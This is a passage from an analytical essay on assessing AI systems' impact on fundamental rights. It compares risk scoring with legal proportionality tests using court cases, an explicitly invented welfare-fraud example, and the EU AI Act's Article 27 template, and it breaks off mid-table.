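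Alexy replies that balancing protects rights, because a serious interference always needs a reason at least as serious. He can also describe an absolute right as one with infinite abstract weight, so that no aim outweighs it, but this amounts to admitting that courts shouldn't weigh some rights at all. Philosophers still disagree about balancing. In *Essays on Freedom and Proportionality*, some contributors defend the idea that people start with a right to everything, which proportionality then limits, while others want courts to abandon proportionality.

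The fire wall objection is stronger against risk scores than against balancing by courts. A court that balances still requires a reason for every interference, while an organisation that accepts every risk below a certain score requires no reason for those it accepts.

### Who does the weighing

Habermas also claimed that balancing has no rational standards, so judges weigh "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". Alexy responds by citing the *Titanic* judgment, in which the Constitutional Court gave an understandable reason for each rating, so critics can see the reasons even if they reject them.

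Stavros Tsakyrakis, a constitutional lawyer, thinks the language of weighing makes a moral choice look like a neutral technique. It can also lead courts to weigh interests that shouldn't count at all. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v Austria* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights let Austria seize a satirical film partly to protect the religious feelings of Catholics, although nobody had to watch it. Those feelings arguably shouldn't have counted against the film-makers.

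Alexy agrees that weighing requires moral argument. "Cripple" was a serious insult because it was humiliating, which is a moral reason. The legal scholar Francisco Urbina argues that this kind of answer leads to a dilemma. Proportionality is either a method of measurement, which fails for lack of a common measure, or ordinary moral reasoning, which gives judges no legal guidance. Möller (2007), in *Balancing and the structure of constitutional rights*, notes that many philosophers reject balancing although constitutional courts around the world practise it.

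I think Alexy's position is stronger than Urbina's for courts, but because precedents, published reasons and appeals limit what a judge can plausibly call "light", not because of his formula. An organisation assessing its own system has none of these constraints unless it creates them, so Urbina's objection is much stronger against an internal assessment.

Tsakyrakis's worry also applies to risk scores. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell argues that a risk analysis should depend on facts and not on the decision-maker's preferences, and that verbal ratings often mix the two. She recommends calculating probabilities and numerical outcomes instead. But harms to rights lack a numerical outcome, so the preferences stay in the analysis. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) goes further and calls engineering risk analysis itself political. Tsakyrakis's worry is probably greatest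 for risk scores, because a score like "severity: 3" can completely hide the moral reasons behind it, whereas a court has to publish its reasons.

Other critics object less to how rights are weighed than to who weighs them. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* attributes the most powerful version of this objection to Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, who argued that constitutional courts take over decisions that belong to parliament. Petersen observes that Alexy's favourite examples avoid this conflict because they are either disputes between private parties, like *Titanic*, or cases in which the Constitutional Court upheld a law. Petersen also finds that when the Court strikes down a law, it usually relies on narrower grounds than a general weighing.

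In *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* (2013), Petersen also examines alternatives to balancing. Courts could stop after the necessity step, intervene only against plainly unreasonable decisions, or define each right by fixed categories. He thinks the criticism of balancing matters in practice only if such alternatives are convincing. They mostly aren't convincing in the university's case. Stopping after necessity would allow the software if it caught even one more cheat than the new questions, whatever it did to students' privacy.

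Alexy answers the democratic objection by leaving stalemates to the legislature. This doesn't transfer to deployers such as universities or banks, which, unlike elected representatives, have no mandate to decide close questions for everybody. A deployer that considers the two sides equal should choose the option that interferes less with rights.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighing rights without scoring them. An assessor describes how people will use the system, from general scenarios down to specific ones, and records which rights each scenario promotes or sets back. Where rights conflict, the assessor uses proportionality to decide which takes priority, and a new fact can overturn that priority. For example, the university's rule might be that fair exams justify watching a candidate, unless the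 camera also shows a private home. A student can dispute a rule like this, which is an advantage over a score of 6. The proposal is still conceptual and leaves a formal model and algorithms to later work.

### Many people, each slightly affected

AI systems often affect many people slightly. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered how to weigh such effects in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The force had used cameras in public places to compare passing faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras twice in Cardiff, once while shopping and once at a protest. The system almost immediately deleted the data of people who didn't match, but by one estimate it had scanned about 500,000 faces in two years.

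Bridges argued that the lower court should have weighed the effect on everyone, not only on him. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that an impact of very little weight doesn't become weightier because other people experience it too, and that balancing requires judgement and is "not a question of simple multiplication".

Bridges still won his appeal. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, the data protection assessment was deficient, and the force hadn't done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The remarks about multiplication therefore didn't decide the case.

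The Court was right that 500,000 glances don't add up to one strip search. But if 500,000 slight intrusions count as one slight intrusion, then 500,000 slight gains in safety should count as one slight gain. This matters because a police force usually justifies such cameras by the safety of the whole public, which consists largely of small gains for many people. Scanning a whole city can also have an effect that no single scan has, such as making people reluctant to attend protests.

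Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave numbers more weight in a 2006 decision on data screening. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched records from universities and registration offices for possible terrorists, using criteria such as age, sex, religion and country of origin. Police in one state collected about 5.2 million records. The Court considered the interference especially serious partly because it affected so many people who had given no cause for suspicion. Alexy points out that the Court spent ten pages justifying this assessment. It held that police may use such screening only where facts show a concrete danger, not just a general threat, to an important interest such as life.

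Gorzoni's *Structuring balancing within rational standards?* uses a data screening decision to test whether the Weight Formula can structure a real judgment. For the 2006 ruling, I would score the interference as serious and certain (4 × 1) and the danger to life as serious (4). If the evidence shows only a general threat, R₂ might be ¼, and W is 4 ÷ (4 × ¼) = 4, so the right prevails. If the danger is concrete, R₂ rises to 1 and W falls to 1, so the legislature may allow the search. These values reproduce the ruling, but I chose them knowing the result. R₂ also has to cover both how likely an attack is and how good the evidence for it is, which the Court could discuss separately.

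How seriously face recognition interferes with rights depends heavily on how it is used. In the later case of *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), Russian police used it to identify a man who had protested peacefully and alone on the Moscow metro, and then to find and arrest him. The European Court of Human Rights found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression. Although the case concerned only one person, the interference was far more serious than in any of the Cardiff scans that produced no match.

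An assessor should therefore record separately what happens to one person, how many people it happens to, and whether the number of people affected has an effect of its own. The university's software would probably rate as moderate for each student, because the filming is long and takes place at home. Multiplying that rating by 10,000 would not better describe how bad the filming is for any of them, but the assessor should still report the number because it shows how widely the university uses the software.

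### What damages measure

Courts sometimes put a number on the severity of a violation when they award damages. In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a German man €400. He had registered for an event on a Commission website by signing in with Facebook, and the sign-in link sent his IP address to the company in the United States without adequate safeguards. The award compensated him for the uncertainty about what would happen to his data. Gasiola and colleagues cite it as a sign that courts can put a monetary value on data protection, but consider money alien to rights such as freedom of expression.

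The €400 that the General Court awarded Bindl can't help to decide whether the welfare agency's scoring is lawful, because the court awarded it for a transfer that was unlawful. If the agency's scoring of 40,000 recipients harmed each of them as much as the transfer harmed Bindl, the total harm would be €16 million. Software that saved €20 million in fraud would then have a net benefit of €4 million, but the scoring could still be unlawful. The Commission also couldn't have sent €400 to every visitor and carried on with the transfers, because the award compensates for a past wrong and doesn't permit future ones.

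The amount awarded is unreliable even as a measure of harm. Bindl had asked for exactly €400 for the transfer, so nobody knows whether the Court would have considered €1,000 more accurate. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes awards no compensation for a serious violation, so an award of zero doesn't mean that the violation was harmless. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), it ruled that Britain couldn't keep the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. It awarded the two applicants their legal costs but no money for distress, because it considered the ruling itself sufficient.

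A large number of court awards can still show a pattern. *Measuring Violations of Human Rights* (Altwicker-Hamori et al., 2016) empirically analyses the Strasbourg court's awards for non-pecuniary damage, meaning harm other than financial loss. Malgieri and Santos cite the study when they say that assessors usually consider a violation's intensity, consequences and duration in judging how grave it is.

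Suppose such an analysis found average awards of €12,000 for one kind of violation and €3,000 for another. That would be good evidence that the Court usually considers the first more serious, and an assessor who ranked them the other way round would need to explain why. But it wouldn't show that the first is four times as bad. The Court awards what it considers fair, without following a published tariff, and it may take local economic conditions into account, so the same suffering can bring different sums in different countries.

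*Quantifying Values* (2026), by Sass, Novelli and Zio, addresses how to quantify values in AI risk. Gasiola and colleagues list it among several works that propose rating scales or parameters for severity. They also suggest gradually inferring how courts weigh interests from past rulings, such as when courts repeatedly prefer one interest to a second and the second to a third. These preferences reveal only the order of the interests. To find out how much more weight courts give one interest than another, an observer has to see them choose between different amounts or probabilities.

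Health economists do this with a method called the standard gamble, in which people say what risk of death they would accept to be cured of an illness. The agency could ask recipients a similar question. If a recipient is indifferent between a guaranteed home visit and a 2% chance of losing a month's benefits, the visit is 2% as bad for her as the lost month. For 300 people who feel as she does, 300 visits would be as bad as six lost months.

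That is a cardinal scale, but it measures how much people mind something. A recipient with savings would fear the lost month less, so her answer would make the same visit look worse, though both women have the same right to privacy at home. The method also assumes that a 2% chance of a harm counts as a fiftieth of the harm, which defenders of rights dispute. The agency could still learn from the answers, for example, that recipients mind home visits far more than its investigators had thought.

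## Evaluating one deployment by both methods

An organisation that scores its AI system for risk and also tests it for proportionality gets two results. If they conflict, it has to decide whether a low score can make up for a weak justification, or a good justification for a high score. Researchers have proposed four ways of combining the methods, which differ in what determines the outcome.

### Four ways to join the methods

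Mantelero keeps the two methods separate. Assessors first rate the impact on each right, however useful the system is, and then weigh competing interests. He calls this balancing an "external factor" because it can make a high impact acceptable without changing its rating. A law that requires the interference can do the same. He argues that without one of these justifications, nobody may accept a high risk to a fundamental right. Article 9 of the AI Act allows "acceptable" risk, but he points out that Article 27 doesn't mention acceptability.

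This is also why he criticises the Dutch interior ministry's questionnaire, which weighs an algorithm's effectiveness against how seriously it affects rights. A rigorous study might show that tracking drivers in real time makes traffic management cheaper, but the impact on the drivers would be the same. Rating the impact before balancing it against the benefits makes it harder for a project's supporters to understate it. However, he gives assessors four ratings and several tables for the impact and much less guidance on the balancing, so a careful assessment could still end with one vague sentence about the public interest.

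Ferrigno and colleagues call their approach definitional balancing, because the weighing produces a rule that also applies to later cases. For example, a public body might use face recognition only if it demonstrably improves safety and no less intrusive means exists. The rule stays open to exceptions, so if new data show that the system is biased, the public body has to recalibrate it or stop using it. A system may also be justified only with safeguards such as bias audits.

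Most of this works without numbers, but the proposal ends with a formula. Assessors rank the rights at stake, and in a list of *y* rights, the right at rank *x* is worth *y* ÷ *x* points. They add the points for rights that the system upholds and subtract the points for those it sets back. If a system sets back the first of two rights and upholds the second, the result is 1 − 2 = −1. If the assessors then add two rights that the system doesn't affect to the bottom of the list, these can count as upheld under the proposal's rules, and the result becomes 2 + 1.33 + 1 − 4 = 0.33. The longer list makes the result positive, although the system hasn't changed. An organisation would do better to adopt the rules and leave out the formula.

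The other two proposals are mainly about how strictly the law should regulate a system. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), wrote while the AI Act was still a draft. They borrow a framework from climate research and build scenarios out of four elements, which they illustrate with software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend:

- the hazard, such as poor training data or a model that nobody can inspect;
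- the exposure, meaning the defendants and the legal principles at stake;
- the vulnerability, such as poverty, or judges who don't understand the software;
- the response, such as a rule against using postal codes that reveal ethnic background.

These elements can make each other worse. Biased data, for instance, do more damage if nobody can see how the model reaches its predictions. Assessors use the scenario to estimate likelihood and severity, each on a five-level scale. A matrix then combines the two estimates into one of four risk categories, from minimal to unacceptable.

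Novelli and colleagues then use a simplified version of Alexy's Weight Formula to check whether the risk category is proportionate. They ask whether protecting the rights at stake justifies the burden that regulation puts on the software's purpose, whereas a court asks whether that purpose justifies interfering with the rights. The burden is scored 1 for minimal risk, 2 for limited, 4 for high and 16 for unacceptable, which means a ban. The importance of protecting the right is scored with the same four values. If the abstract weights are equal, assessors divide the burden by the importance, and the category is proportionate if the result is between 1 and 4. The burden may be up to four times the importance because the proposal follows the safety principle that only a "grossly disproportionate" burden excuses someone from reducing a risk.

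The range is too wide to settle many cases. If the importance is 4, the duties for high-risk systems give 4 ÷ 4 = 1 and a ban gives 16 ÷ 4 = 4. Both results are within the range, so the test doesn't determine whether to regulate the system or ban it.

Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as balancing harm against purpose, and then risk against the burden of regulation. They argue that legislators choose the lowest category that still keeps the risk acceptable. On their reading, harm to the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, yet a very low probability of that harm may still move the system from the banned category to the high-risk one. That is reasonable for a rare malfunction, but it shouldn't help an organisation whose system is designed to infringe the core of a right.

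| Proposal | What it decides | What is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Mantelero | Whether the impact on each right is acceptable | The rating, unless a competing interest prevails |
| Ferrigno and colleagues | Under what conditions a use is justified | Whether the facts still meet the conditions |
| Novelli and colleagues | Which risk category fits a scenario | The burden of regulation compared with the importance of the right |
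| Gasiola and colleagues | How strictly to regulate a system | The system's purpose, then the burden of reducing the remaining risk |

Mantelero's order of work and Ferrigno's conditional rules are the most useful to a deployer, because it has to decide whether to use a system but can't choose how strictly the law regulates that system.

### An invented city with 20,000 recipients

The city in this example and all its figures are invented. It pays welfare benefits to 20,000 people and overpays 400 of them by an average of €1,500 a year, mostly because they report a new job or a change in their household late. Investigators can check 1,000 people a year. They interview each person and ask for three months of bank statements.

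The city has tried three ways of choosing whom to check. A machine learning model uses 40 pieces of data about every recipient from the benefit, tax, housing and vehicle registers. A simple rule uses only three facts from the benefit file, namely irregular earnings, a recent change of household and the time since the last check. The third way is to pick people at random.

| | Model | Simple rule | Random checks |
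|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid people found | 150 | 110 | 20 |
| Correctly paid people flagged | 850 | 890 | 980 |
| Share of the 19,600 correctly paid people | 4.3% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Share of the 400 overpaid people found | 37.5% | 27.5% | 5% |
| Data used about each recipient | 40 items | 3 items | None |

If someone hands in their papers late, the city suspends their benefits until a caseworker has read the papers. This happens to 30 of the 850 correctly paid people whom the model flags, and they go without benefits for a month on average. They can go to court after the city's final decision, but by then their rent is long overdue.

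### Scoring the city's model

An assessor who treats wrong flags as the hazard would start with the 4.3%. In the matrix that Novelli and colleagues use, this falls into the lowest likelihood band (0 to 20%). A moderate or serious harm in that band counts as minimal risk, and the worst possible harm counts only as limited risk. The simple rule and the random checks fall into the same band, so the city can't use the matrix to choose between them.

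The exact percentages do differ, and the model does best. All three methods flag 1,000 people, so each additional overpaid person a method finds means one fewer correctly paid person flagged. A city that looked only at its error rate would therefore choose the model, which uses the most data about everyone.

If the assessor instead scored the chance of at least one wrong flag a year, the likelihood would move to the top band, where a moderate harm counts as high risk and a serious one as unacceptable.

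The suspensions show why the assessor should rate each harm separately. They affect only 0.15% of correctly paid recipients, so the matrix again rates the risk as minimal, even if the assessor rates a month without income as serious. With the Catalan method, the assessor would at least record high gravity and high effort alongside the low exposure, and an assessor who starts with severity would examine the suspensions first.

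None of these scores includes the reading of the registers, which is certain to happen to all 20,000 recipients. An assessor could try to add it by counting each wrong flag as one unit of harm. The model causes 40 fewer wrong flags than the simple rule, but it reads 37 more pieces of data about each recipient. Since 40 ÷ 20,000 = 0.002, the model does less harm overall only if that extra reading harms a person less than one five-hundredth as much as a wrong flag does.

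The city may reply that the model also finds 40 more overpaid people. If finding one of them is worth as much as avoiding four wrong flags, the advantage grows to 40 + 160 = 200 units. The model would then be preferable if the extra reading per person were less than 200 ÷ 20,000, or one hundredth, as bad as a wrong flag. This calculation shows what the city has to believe to prefer the model. But no measurement can establish whether having its software read someone's tax and housing records is a fiftieth or a thousandth as bad as asking for their bank statements.

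### Testing whether the city may use it

Suppose a law allows the city to link these registers to check entitlement. Recovering overpaid public money is a legitimate aim, but the city shouldn't call it "fighting fraud". Most of the 400 people have only reported something late, and that label would make the aim look more important than it is.

The model easily passes the suitability step because it finds seven and a half times as many overpaid people as random checks do, although 85% of its flags are wrong. The EU Court of Justice accepted a similar share of wrong matches in the passenger data case, but only under strict limits and to fight terrorism and serious crime.

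Necessity is harder. The simple rule is milder because it uses only three facts that the city already holds, but it finds 110 overpaid people instead of 150. Under the strict EU test, an alternative must be equally effective, so the rule doesn't make the model unnecessary. Alexy's definition, which Novelli and colleagues quote, is a little looser and requires means that are "broadly speaking, equally suitable". Even so, it is hard to call a method that finds 27% fewer people broadly equal.

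The comparison changes if the city may adjust the alternative. There are at least two ways to make up the difference of 40:

- **More checks.** If 11% of the people whom the rule flags are always overpaid, 1,364 checks would find 150 of them. The city would need more investigators, and 1,214 correctly paid people would have to hand over their bank statements, which is 364 more than with the model. The real number would probably be higher still, because the most suspicious cases come first.
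- **Reminders.** The city could send everyone a monthly text message asking about changes in work or household. If this prevented 56 overpayments and the rule still found 27.5% of the remaining 344, the city would prevent or find about 150 cases without flagging anyone extra.

More checks would make the rule as effective as the model, but the rule would no longer be clearly milder. The city would have to weigh a slight intrusion for 20,000 people against a deeper one for at least 364, so the necessity step would require some balancing. The reminders are a better alternative because they barely intrude on anyone. The city doesn't know whether they would prevent 56 overpayments because it has never tried them. Since the city is proposing to interfere with people's rights, it should test the reminders before it claims to need the model.

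If the reminders don't work, the city has to weigh 40 more detections a year against the certainty that the model will read 20,000 recipients' records. Forty detections are worth at most €60,000 a year, or €3 per recipient. Finding a mistake early also helps the person who was overpaid, because it keeps the debt small, and someone on welfare can hardly repay €1,500.

The figure of 40 is uncertain, unlike the reading of the records. If the results come from a single trial with two separate groups of 1,000, the true difference could plausibly be between about 11 and 69.

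A court that leaves the city some discretion might accept the model. But the city would do better to start with the simple rule and the reminders, because together they may achieve nearly everything the model does. This conclusion would change if the model worked just as well with data from the benefit file alone, since most of the extra intrusion would then disappear. It might also change if the model found 300 people instead of 150.

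The formula for checking risk categories doesn't help the city choose between the model and the rule. If protecting the recipients' privacy has an importance of 2, the high-risk duties give 4 ÷ 2 = 2, which is proportionate, and a ban gives 16 ÷ 2 = 8, which is not. That is a reason for legislators not to ban such models.

### If the errors fall on one ethnic group

Suppose that 510 of the model's 850 wrong flags fall on an ethnic minority with 2,000 correctly paid members, although overpayments are no more common in that group. The model then wrongly flags 25.5% of them, compared with 1.9% of the other 17,600. The average is still 4.3%, so a score based on the average doesn't change.

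The score changes only if the assessor rates the minority separately. At 25.5%, the likelihood moves up one band in the matrix, which raises a moderate harm from minimal to limited risk, or a serious harm from minimal to high. Mantelero insists on rating such groups separately. In his example of a face recognition system trained mainly on white faces, exposure should refer to the people the system recognises less accurately, not to everyone who passes the camera.

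He also criticises an early version of the HUDERIA method, drafted by the Alan Turing Institute, for rating harms by the absolute number of people affected. Its lowest band covers up to 10,000 people. A health system that discriminated against all 5,000 people in a country who have a rare disease would therefore get the lowest rating, and so would the city's 510 wrong flags.

The legal assessment changes much more. The city now has to justify why members of the minority are 13 times as likely as other people to face a needless investigation. If the simple rule spreads its errors evenly, it wrongly flags only 4.5% of the minority, far fewer than the model does. Forty more detections can hardly justify the difference, so the model fails the legal test. If the software used ethnic origin itself to select people, the city would have to stop using it immediately, because EU equality law almost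 never allows direct racial discrimination in welfare.

The city could try to correct the model. Suppose the new version spreads its errors evenly but finds only 120 overpaid people. This removes the worst harm and improves the score for discrimination, but it also removes most of the reason for having the model, which now finds only ten more people than the simple rule. A difference that small could easily be due to chance in a trial of this size.

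Amsterdam had a similar experience with a real system called Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it flagged. The city revised the model after tests showed bias. But the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases, including one against women, remained when the city piloted the system on real applications. The Fund says the pilot showed that the system was still not "fair and effective", and that the city then scrapped it.

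Amsterdam could reach this conclusion because it had tested for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contrasts this with Rotterdam, which had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias either. An organisation that hasn't tested for bias can report only its average error rate, which may give it a low score. The missing figures should count against it in a proportionality test, as the missing information about SyRI counted against the Dutch government.

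Under Ferrigno and colleagues' approach, the city could prepare for such a finding by adopting a rule before the launch: "We will use the model only while it finds clearly more overpayments than any milder method, wrongly flags no ethnic group much more often than others, and leaves every decision about money to a caseworker." If an audit then found the 25.5%, the city would already have agreed to correct the model or switch it off. It would still have to define "clearly" and "much", preferably in figures and before anyone sees the results.

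### If the city adds a right of appeal

In this version, the errors are spread evenly again, and people can appeal as soon as the city suspends their benefits. The city tells them why the model flagged them and starts paying again within three days of the appeal. An official from outside the investigation team then decides the case.

Suppose 24 of the 30 people appeal on the first day. Without appeals, the 30 spent a total of about 900 days without money. Now the 24 wait three days each and the other six still wait 30, for a total of 252 days. The number of wrong suspensions is the same, so only a method that also rates gravity and effort would show this improvement. The six who don't appeal are no better off, and they may be the ones who find official letters hardest to understand, so the city should telephone them.

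The appeal also affects necessity. The model finds the same 150 overpaid people with or without an appeal, but it does less harm with one. Unless the appeals cost an unreasonable amount, using the model with an appeal is a milder and equally effective alternative, so suspending benefits without one was never necessary. The city therefore can't present the appeal as an extra that makes up for an intrusive system.

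In the balancing step, the appeal makes the suspensions much easier to defend. It makes no difference to the reading of 20,000 people's records, and it doesn't help the 820 correctly paid people who are flagged but keep their benefits, since they have no suspension to appeal. It wouldn't make the discriminatory version of the model defensible either, because members of the minority would still face far more investigations and would have to spend more time appealing.

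| Version of the case | Score for wrong flags | Result of the proportionality test | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Minimal | Doubtful | The city hasn't tested reminders, and the gain over the simple rule is modest |
| Errors concentrated in a minority | Minimal on average, higher for the minority | Fails | The simple rule finds nearly as many people without the unequal treatment |
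| Bias corrected, 120 people found | Minimal | Probably fails | The model may be no better than the simple rule |
| Original model with an appeal | Minimal, with less severe suspensions | Suspensions defensible, reading of records still doubtful | The appeal limits the loss of income but not the use of data |

The average score for wrong flags is the same in all four rows, although the city would have good reason to treat the four versions differently. More detailed scoring reflects the minority's error rate and the shorter suspensions, but no error score, however detailed, shows whether the city could manage without the model.

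### What each method demands

The two methods also require different work from the city, before the launch and afterwards.

| | Risk scoring | Proportionality test |
|---|---|---|
| Stop conditions | The residual risk stays above the limit, or an answer on the form blocks the project | There is no legal basis or legitimate aim, the system infringes the essence of a right, or it fails any step |
| Alternatives | Mainly other designs and safeguards for the same system, unless the form asks about not using AI | Every realistic milder option, including those without AI |
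| Burden of proof | The assessor gives reasons for each rating, and a harm that nobody has looked for may get a low one | The organisation has to justify the interference, so missing evidence weakens its case |
| Safeguards | They count if they lower a rating | The organisation has to adopt those that reduce the intrusion at a reasonable cost, and still needs a justification for the rest |
| Monitoring | Error rates, affected groups and the severity of harm | The same figures, and whether the system still does better than milder options |

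The two methods share only part of this work. Both can use the count of wrong flags and the separate figure for the minority. The trial of the simple rule is essential for the proportionality test, but many scoring forms would not require it. Conversely, a lawyer who only compared the model with the rule might miss the 30 suspended payments, which a careful list of possible harms would include.

The difference in monitoring could matter most after a year or two. Suppose people's working lives change and the model finds only 115 overpaid people in its second year, while the simple rule would still find 110. Wrong flags rise from 850 to 885, and the error rate from 4.3% to 4.5%. Hardly anyone would review a system because of that increase, but the model has lost almost all its advantage over the rule, and the city no longer has a good reason to read everyone's tax and housing records.

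Article 27 of the AI Act requires deployers to update the information in their assessment when it changes. Mantelero interprets this as a duty to revise the assessment itself, including the measures against the risks. But because Article 27 doesn't require deployers to consider milder alternatives, a city could keep its assessment up to date without noticing that the simple rule had come to perform as well as the AI system.

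To notice it, the city has to keep testing the alternatives. Of the 1,000 people it checks each year, it could choose 200 with the simple rule, 100 at random, and 700 with the model. At the original rates, this would mean at most about 21 fewer detections a year. The random checks would also show how many overpaid people both the model and the rule miss.

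## Checking a finished assessment

A reviewer usually sees an assessment after the organisation has chosen its system, and often has little more than the completed form. Careful work and guesswork can look the same there, so the reviewer has to find out which entries are backed by evidence and request evidence for the rest.

### Who receives the results

Article 27(3) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires deployers to include the completed template when they notify the market surveillance authority of a FRIA's results. A system may already be running when anyone outside the organisation first reads the template, because the notification isn't a request for permission.

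FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes what other outsiders can see:

- Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents kept under the Act if they need them for their work. In some situations they can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a system.
- The public can read a summary of a FRIA in an EU database, but not if the system serves law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control.

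In those excepted areas, data protection authorities act as market surveillance authorities, and much of the outside scrutiny therefore depends on them. FRA reported in 2024 that some of them were already short of resources.

In similar cases, Article 27(2) allows a deployer to rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. If a small town borrows a large city's assessment, the reviewer should check how the two places differ. The software may be identical, but the town may have different groups of residents, fewer caseworkers to catch mistakes and cheaper alternatives.

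### The draft template

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use. Its questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), from the process in which the deployer will use the system to the measures it will take if something goes wrong. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must carry out a FRIA, when they must do so and how their duties relate to the provider's.

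Article 27(1) does not require scores or a test of necessity and proportionality, and the Commission's description of the draft mentions neither. If the final questions follow the article as closely as the Commission suggests, a deployer could answer all of them without using either method.

FRA helped to develop the draft, and its own approach goes further. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, a set of slides by Van der Have on the agency's study, divides an assessment into four parts. The assessor describes the system and its purpose, identifies the people it may affect, works out which rights are at stake and how to protect them, and considers necessity and proportionality. A deployer that voluntarily adds this last part will be much better prepared for a legal challenge.

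Some deployers will already have explained elsewhere why they are using the system. The combined Catalan template from DPD en Xarxa has sections on necessity and proportionality and on the opinions of the people concerned, both in its data protection half. A deployer that copied only the other half into the EU form would leave out its reasons for using the system, so a reviewer should ask for the whole document.

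The Commission is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. It also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised the draft a week after it appeared but took no position on it. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article behind the template for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. A questionnaire can't extend the duty to more deployers, but it could at least include questions about whom the deployer consulted and what changed as a result.

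It would help reviewers a great deal if the template also asked which event each likelihood estimate refers to and which milder alternatives the deployer has measured. The Commission plans to turn the final template into an automated online tool, which can easily reject a blank field but can't verify that a "low" rating is correct.

### How organisations assess rights at present

FRA's study is the best available evidence of what reviewers should expect. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the agency conducted 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviews covered systems used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. FRA also held focus groups and interviews with 18 members of the public.

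None of the providers and deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some relied on assumptions. One organisation uses software to search for information about asylum seekers' home countries, and its representative called it an "unspoken premise" that the system doesn't compromise the rights to asylum, a fair trial and non-discrimination. Another organisation, which uses AI in employment, measured bias by gender and age. This raised awareness but led to no new process or policy.

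More people knew that AI can discriminate than in a similar FRA study from 2020. They knew much less about other rights. In four of the five areas, no provider or deployer named the right most closely connected with their work.

| Area | Right that nobody mentioned | How a system might affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Education (Article 14 of the Charter) | Software underrates a child's reading, and the school teaches her at too low a level |
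| Employment | Choosing an occupation and engaging in work (Article 15) | Software repeatedly filters out a qualified applicant |
| Law enforcement | Presumption of innocence and right of defence (Article 48) | Software marks a report of theft as probably false, and police treat the person who made it as a fraudster |
| Public benefits | Social security and social assistance (Article 34) | Software contributes to an unjustified refusal |

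In the fifth area, asylum, two providers saw no risk to the right to asylum. One makes software that recognises dialects, which officials use to check where an applicant comes from. When the interviewer asked about the risk, the provider denied it but later said the results might influence the decision. An expert explained that if the software gets the dialect wrong, officials will presume the applicant is lying.

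A reviewer can therefore find omissions fairly quickly by comparing the rights on the form with the ones FRA lists for that area. For public benefits, FRA's list also includes human dignity, freedom of expression and equality before the law. One expert's organisation has a simplified method that covers 50 rights and excludes irrelevant ones at the start, based on what the system does and where. This saves time, but nobody will rate an excluded right, so the reviewer needs the reasons for each exclusion.

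### Safeguards that nobody has tested

The interviewees mentioned many safeguards, such as removing personal details from data, testing for bias, training staff and publishing the code. FRA found it unclear in most cases why they had chosen a measure and whether anyone had tested it. The safeguards also didn't cover all the risks the interviewees had identified.

Human oversight was the most popular general safeguard. Its value depends on whether staff disagree with the system when it is wrong. One interviewee, who works on software that helps to assess social insurance applications, stressed that a person makes the decision, but admitted that this person might just accept the suggestion. In asylum cases, one deployer sends its reports on possible security risks to the authorities and never hears back, so it can't find out how many were mistaken.

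FRA defines mitigation as reducing an interference to an acceptable level. "Acceptable" is stricter here than it sounds, because the organisation must avoid the interference or reduce it until it is justified. In FRA's example, an office may collect a person's phone number if it has to call them back, but should delete the number afterwards. A reviewer who finds "acceptable residual risk" on a form can therefore ask what justifies the remaining interference.

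Some interviewees had also persuaded themselves that their systems weren't high-risk, one because the system didn't process personal data and another because safeguards had ruled out all risks. FRA points out that such reasons have no link to the Act's definition. The second is also circular, since it uses the expected result of an assessment to argue that none is needed. Riehle, summarising the study for the law journal eucrim, says the main weaknesses of self-assessment are gaps in knowledge and the potential for minimal compliance. FRA's answer is independent oversight by bodies with enough money, staff and expertise in fundamental rights.

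With 38 interviews, the study can't show what share of European organisations neglect these rights. It also took place before the high-risk rules applied and before deployers had a template, so practice may improve. But a template that only lists the relevant rights would mainly raise awareness. I expect untested safeguards to remain a problem for longer, because testing them takes time and money.

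### Whether two assessors would agree

Neither the Catalan pilots nor FRIAct's fictitious bank example measures how closely two competent teams' ratings would agree if they assessed the same system separately.

The nearest evidence comes from FRA's interviews, in which people discussing the same system sometimes disagreed on whether it was high-risk. FRA suggests that they interpreted the Act differently or knew different things about the system. People who disagree on a yes-or-no classification seem unlikely to agree reliably on four levels of severity for a dozen rights.

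A regulator could measure agreement cheaply by giving the same file to two teams. The simplest result is the share of identical ratings, but this can flatter a method. Suppose each team rates 40 impacts and uses the levels equally often:

| Level | Ratings by each team | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 20% |
| Medium | 24 | 60% |
| High | 6 | 15% |
| Very high | 2 | 5% |

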